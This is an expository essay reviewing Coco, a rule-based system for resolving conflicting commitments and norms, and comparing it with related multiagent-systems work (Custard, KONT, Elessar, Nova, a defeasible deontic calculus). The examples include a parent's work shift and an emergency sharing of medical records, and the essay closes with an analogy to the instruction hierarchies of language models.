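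Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues studied people who share data under several commitments that can conflict. Their model picks the commitment that best supports the user's values, such as privacy or safety. In a study of 396 users, values, the recency of a commitment and the type of norm each improved predictions of which resolution a user would prefer. A similar study could test whether Coco's dominance rules match the priorities of the people they affect. It could start with recency, which Ajmeri and colleagues list as a basis for dominance that Coco does not yet support.

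### Getting the facts from a database

Coco also needs someone to supply the facts in each snapshot. Two related systems, Cupid and Custard, address that part of the problem. Amit Chopra of Lancaster University developed both with Singh. The two systems are easy to confuse with Coco because all three deal with the states of commitments.

Cupid is a language for defining commitments over a database of events. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a merchant who quotes a price, which creates a commitment to the customer. If the customer pays within ten time units, the commitment detaches, and the merchant must then have the goods shipped within five time units of payment. Database queries determine whether the commitment is detached, fulfilled, expired or violated.

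Chopra and Singh's *Custard* extends the approach to authorisations, prohibitions and powers. It describes a compiler that turns short definitions of norms into queries in SQL, the standard database language. Even for simple norms, the queries are about ten times as long as the definitions, and writing them by hand would be tedious and error-prone.

As described in these papers, neither system ranks conflicting commitments. Given records of Alice's illness, Bob's shift and their visit to Carol, Custard could report that Bob fulfilled his duty to Alice and violated his duty to Steve. Coco could then establish that the first duty excuses the second.

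This suggests a way to combine Custard and Coco, although the papers do not describe such a system. Custard would find the detached instances and when they detached, and pass this information to Coco as facts. People would still have to supply the dominance rules and the background knowledge about which duties conflict. Coco would return the commitments that stand, and only those could count as violated.

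Combining Coco with Custard could help with a problem in the example with Amy, where Coco has no rule that keeps her visit true after 11. Chopra and Singh prove that an event stays on record once Custard has recorded it. But violations stay on record too, so either Coco would have to run before Custard recorded Bob's absence as a violation, or the definition of a violation would need an exception for overridden commitments.

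The parties might also hold different records. If Steve's database shows Bob's absence but not Alice's illness, Coco would find a violation using Steve's records and an excuse using Bob's. King and colleagues address a similar problem by generating extra messages that forward the relevant events, so that debtor and creditor reach compatible conclusions about a commitment. In this example, Steve would need to learn about Alice's illness, which is not part of Bob's commitment to him, so the messages would also have to cover anything that might override that commitment.

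## What does Coco offer an agent that serves several stakeholders?

The poster from April 2016 has a second conflict, this time over Alice's medical records. Bob takes Alice to an emergency room, where the physician, Dave, needs records that her pediatrician, Carol, holds. Privacy law forbids Carol to share some of them without Bob's consent. She doesn't have it, but because this is an emergency, she shares them anyway. (The example would work better if Bob were out of reach. He has just brought Alice in, so Dave could ask him.)

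Jiang and colleagues write this as two norms of the hospital. A prohibition forbids a pediatrician to share a child's health information without the guardian's consent. An authorization allows it, even without consent, if an emergency physician is treating the child. Both apply to Carol, so a dominance rule ranks them. With E for the physician and C for the child, it reads:

```
caregiverR(E, C, T) ∧ emPhysician(E) ∧ treat(E, C, T)
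∧ isInstOf(A, shareAut) ∧ object(A, C)
∧ isInstOf(B, sharePro) ∧ object(B, C)
    → dominates(A, B, T)
```

The authorization overrides the prohibition, so Carol does not violate it by sharing the records.

The rule sensibly stops applying when Dave stops treating Alice. But the predicate for sharing, sharePHI(P, C, T), specifies the pediatrician, the child and the time, but not the recipient. On a literal reading, Carol could send the records to a newspaper while Dave is treating Alice without violating anything. The authorization also only permits Carol to share the records, so Dave would need a commitment from her to have a claim on them.

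Hospitals already handle such cases with break-glass access control. In the version by Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014), a user can override a denial of access in an urgent case, but then faces extra monitoring and has to justify the override afterwards. Jiang and colleagues address a different question, whether the user *should* override the control. The two approaches complement each other, since Carol could use Coco to determine whether sharing is justified, and the break-glass system could log what she shared and with whom.

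### Reasons that other people can check

Suppose the hospital's privacy officer asks Carol why she shared the records. She can point to one rule and three facts: Dave is an emergency physician, he is Alice's caregiver, and he was treating her at the time. The officer can check the facts and dispute the rule without studying the rest of the program. Ajmeri and colleagues do not describe a tool that writes such explanations, but a person could work this one out in a few minutes.

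Coco's approach is more valuable when an agent serves several people. An agent that serves only Bob can reasonably settle conflicts by his preferences, but if it also has duties to Alice and Steve, they will want to know whose preferences it used. Oren and colleagues' preference-based pruning would raise that question. It would also remove Carol's duty of privacy, so the duty would no longer apply the next time anyone asked for Alice's records. Under Coco, the duty returns when the emergency ends.

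Criado and colleagues' optimisation could resolve a conflict for which nobody had written a ranking, whereas Coco would leave it unresolved. But Carol would then have to tell the privacy officer that sharing had scored best, which is harder to dispute than a rule about emergency physicians.

Coco's explanation stops at the dominance rule, though. It shows that emergency treatment outranked privacy, but not why anyone ranked them that way.

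### Who writes the precedence rules?

Ajmeri and colleagues do not address how Coco would help an agent that serves several stakeholders. In the poster, they suggest that designers may elicit norms from stakeholders when building a system, but they do not say what to do if the stakeholders disagree about precedence.

Few people would disagree about whether Bob should leave work for a sick child, but he might rank Alice's school play above his shift while Steve ranks it below. Coco would work equally well with either ranking, so whoever writes the rule decides whose ranking applies.

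Ajmeri and colleagues suggest, as future work, basing precedence on the legal principle that a higher court's decision overrides a lower court's. This could settle a conflict between a hospital's policy and a ward's. It is less useful for Alice and Steve, since neither has authority over the other.

Another option is to combine stakeholders' norms through formal argumentation. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) proposes an architecture that does this, even if the stakeholders hold different ethical theories. The paper leaves open how to rank the values behind conflicting arguments and how to treat all stakeholders fairly.

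*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Coco, sets out a research agenda on the same question ten years later. It proposes that organisations measure how far their norms have drifted from their members' values. They would then consider changes to the norms, including their priorities, and choose among them by a fair and transparent process. Members could also contest a norm by breaking it in a low-risk way and giving their reasons.

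Coco would hide some of the evidence needed to decide when to revise a norm. Patterns of deviation are one proposed sign that a norm needs revision, but Coco never counts an overridden commitment as violated. Bob could miss thirty shifts a year because other commitments overrode them, and a count of violations would still show perfect compliance.

### What Bob still owes Steve

For the same reason, Bob owes Steve nothing for a missed shift, not even a phone call, though most employers would expect a call however good the excuse.

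A natural remedy is to use *contrary-to-duty obligations*, secondary obligations that take effect when someone violates a primary one. For example, Bob ought to be at work, but if he isn't, he ought to tell Steve. Ajmeri and colleagues mention the literature on these obligations, citing Prakken and Sergot (1996), but do not build them into Coco.

Copying the idea directly would fail, because the secondary duty would wait for a violation that the override prevents. Bob's absence has to trigger it instead, and Coco's existing format can express that:

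```
debtor:      Ee, where employer(Ee, Er, T)
creditor:    Er, where employer(Ee, Er, T)
antecedent:  workhour(Ee, Er, T) ∧ ¬atWork(Ee, Er, T)
consequent:  told(Ee, Er, T)
deadline:    1
```

Bob now has an hour to tell Steve that he is absent, whether or not the absence is excused. A similar schema could require him to make up the time. The dominance rules should not rank the guardian duty above the duty to tell Steve. Otherwise the conflict rule as printed could excuse Bob from phoning Steve because he took Alice to the doctor, although he could easily do both.

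Telling Steve why would help too. In his 2019 dissertation, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, Ajmeri develops Poros, a method in which an agent that deviates from a norm shares the circumstances with other agents. In his simulations, agents that took these circumstances into account satisfied more of their users' goals than agents that did not.

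### Comparing whole sets of norms

Later research offers several alternatives to a hand-written ranking. One is to compare complete sets of norms and let people choose among them. *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) scores each set on liveness (roughly, what the norms let people achieve) and safety (roughly, what harm they guard against).

The evaluation uses a simulated hospital. Liveness is the share of 48 surgical procedures that the norms support. Safety is the share of the supported procedures that the hospital's own physicians perform. The strict norms never let outside physicians operate, while the relaxed norms let them operate when normal practice breaks down.

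| Situation | Strict: liveness | Strict: safety | Relaxed: liveness | Relaxed: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Server failure | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

In an emergency, the relaxed norms support 35 procedures instead of 5, but outside physicians perform about 30 of them. The table also shows a weakness in the safety score, which can be perfect even when a hospital performs no procedures. During a server failure, the strict norms support none and still score 1.00.

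Scores like these could help stakeholders see what they would give up under each set of norms, but Kont does not select a set. It also cannot represent Carol's dilemma, because Kafalı and colleagues exclude any set of norms that both authorizes and prohibits the same act if the conditions for the authorization imply those for the prohibition. Carol's two norms meet this condition, so a designer would have to write the emergency exception into the prohibition before using Kont.

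### Weighing everyone's values

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ranking with a calculation. Its example is a phone app that decides who may see its user's location. Frank, a student, is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has promised to share his location with his mother, Grace, and enjoys sharing it widely. Harold values his privacy and has forbidden Frank to share his location publicly.

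The app scores each option by how well it serves four values for each man: pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. For each value, it computes a shortfall:

weight × (best score − this option's score) / (best score − worst score)

S is the sum of an option's shortfalls, and R is the largest of them. The app combines the two into Q, using a number k between 0 and 1:

Q = k (S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min) + (1 − k) (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

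The minimum and maximum are taken over the available options. With k = 0.5, the results are:

| Share with | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The app chooses the option with the lowest Q, so it tells only Grace. Sharing with everyone has a smaller total shortfall, but Harold's privacy accounts for 4 of the 4.5 points.

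Somebody still has to set the priorities, now through the weights and k. If k were above 0.75, sharing with everyone would win. Lowering the weight of Harold's privacy from 4 to 3 would produce a tie, so he has a reason to exaggerate how much he cares about it. Elessar also lets people trade duties against other benefits, because a broken norm only affects an option's scores. Under Coco's rule, by contrast, no benefit to Steve could outweigh Alice's need for a doctor.

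The team surveyed 58 university students about privacy and used their answers to simulate a society of 580 agents. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies, which were following the primary user's preferences, choosing the most restrictive option, and choosing the most common preference. In a society with mixed attitudes to privacy, Elessar had the highest average experience, at 1.305 against 1.276 for the next best. The worst individual experience improved more, from −1.138 to −0.568. That is encouraging, but Elessar would be expected to do well on this measure because its formula favors options that protect whoever would lose most. In a society where most people cared little about privacy, choosing the most common preference gave a very slightly higher average than Elessar.

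### Negotiating the norms

*Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) lets the parties bargain over the norms themselves. It is the only one of these later papers to cite Coco. It groups Coco with centralised methods that can settle clear-cut contradictions but don't represent all parties equally in a tradeoff.

In one example, a government agency asks for access to patients' records, and the hospital responds with a prohibition. The agency asks again, this time only for national security cases, and the hospital narrows the permission from the whole agency to a government officer. Neither side had proposed this norm at the start, and Coco could not have produced it because it can only choose among the norms it already has.

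Sixteen computer science students played the agency against a program that played the hospital. With Nova, the average of the two sides' scores was 0.50 in both versions of the task, compared with 0.28 and 0.33 with a simpler bargaining strategy. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.08 and 0.09). In the version that let the agency accept more limits, students rated their agreements significantly higher with Nova (7.78 out of 10, compared with 4.56).

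The patients take no part in this negotiation, although the records are about them. Agreements took between eight and nine rounds on average, so Carol and Dave would have to negotiate before the emergency. Coco could then apply their agreement.

### Letting the latest statement win

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) derives precedence from the order in which someone states their norms. If your sister forbids you to cook vegetables and later says that you must *help* cook them, helping becomes an exception to the ban. If she says them in the opposite order, the ban cancels the requirement to help. The paper has twelve theorems on such cases and no experiment.

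This saves people from writing dominance rules, but it could cause serious problems in Carol's hospital. If the hospital first prohibits sharing records and later permits it for emergency physicians, the permission works as an exception. If the hospital then reissues its general privacy policy, the exception disappears, whereas Coco's dominance rule would preserve it.

The calculus also covers only one person's or institution's norms at a time. In Bob's case, it would let Steve's statement prevail if he spoke last. Olson and colleagues leave combining different people's norms to future work. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) partly addresses this with a method for learning what a population believes from what its members say. The method could help an agent learn how most people rank a sick child against a shift, although the majority view may still be unfair to Steve. The dissertation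 also tests an implementation of the calculus on synthetic data, using an assistant that follows users' changing privacy norms.

### Language models that rank instructions

Companies that train language models face a similar problem. A model can receive conflicting instructions from the company that trained it, the business that built a product with it, and the person using that product. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that deploy Claude, then to users, although this order is not strict.

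The comparison with Coco is only an analogy. A solver applies Coco's rules exactly, whereas a language model learns from training how to interpret such a document and may misinterpret it. The rankings also differ, because Coco ranks particular commitments in particular circumstances. Steve's claim on Bob can take priority on an ordinary day but not when Alice is ill. Under a fixed ranking that put Steve above Alice, Bob would go to work on both days. A fixed ranking is closer to the ranking of courts that Ajmeri and colleagues left to future work.

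Anthropic's constitution also gives users some protections that a business cannot remove. For example, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. Coco has no equivalent for Steve, who can lose his claim on Bob without hearing about it.
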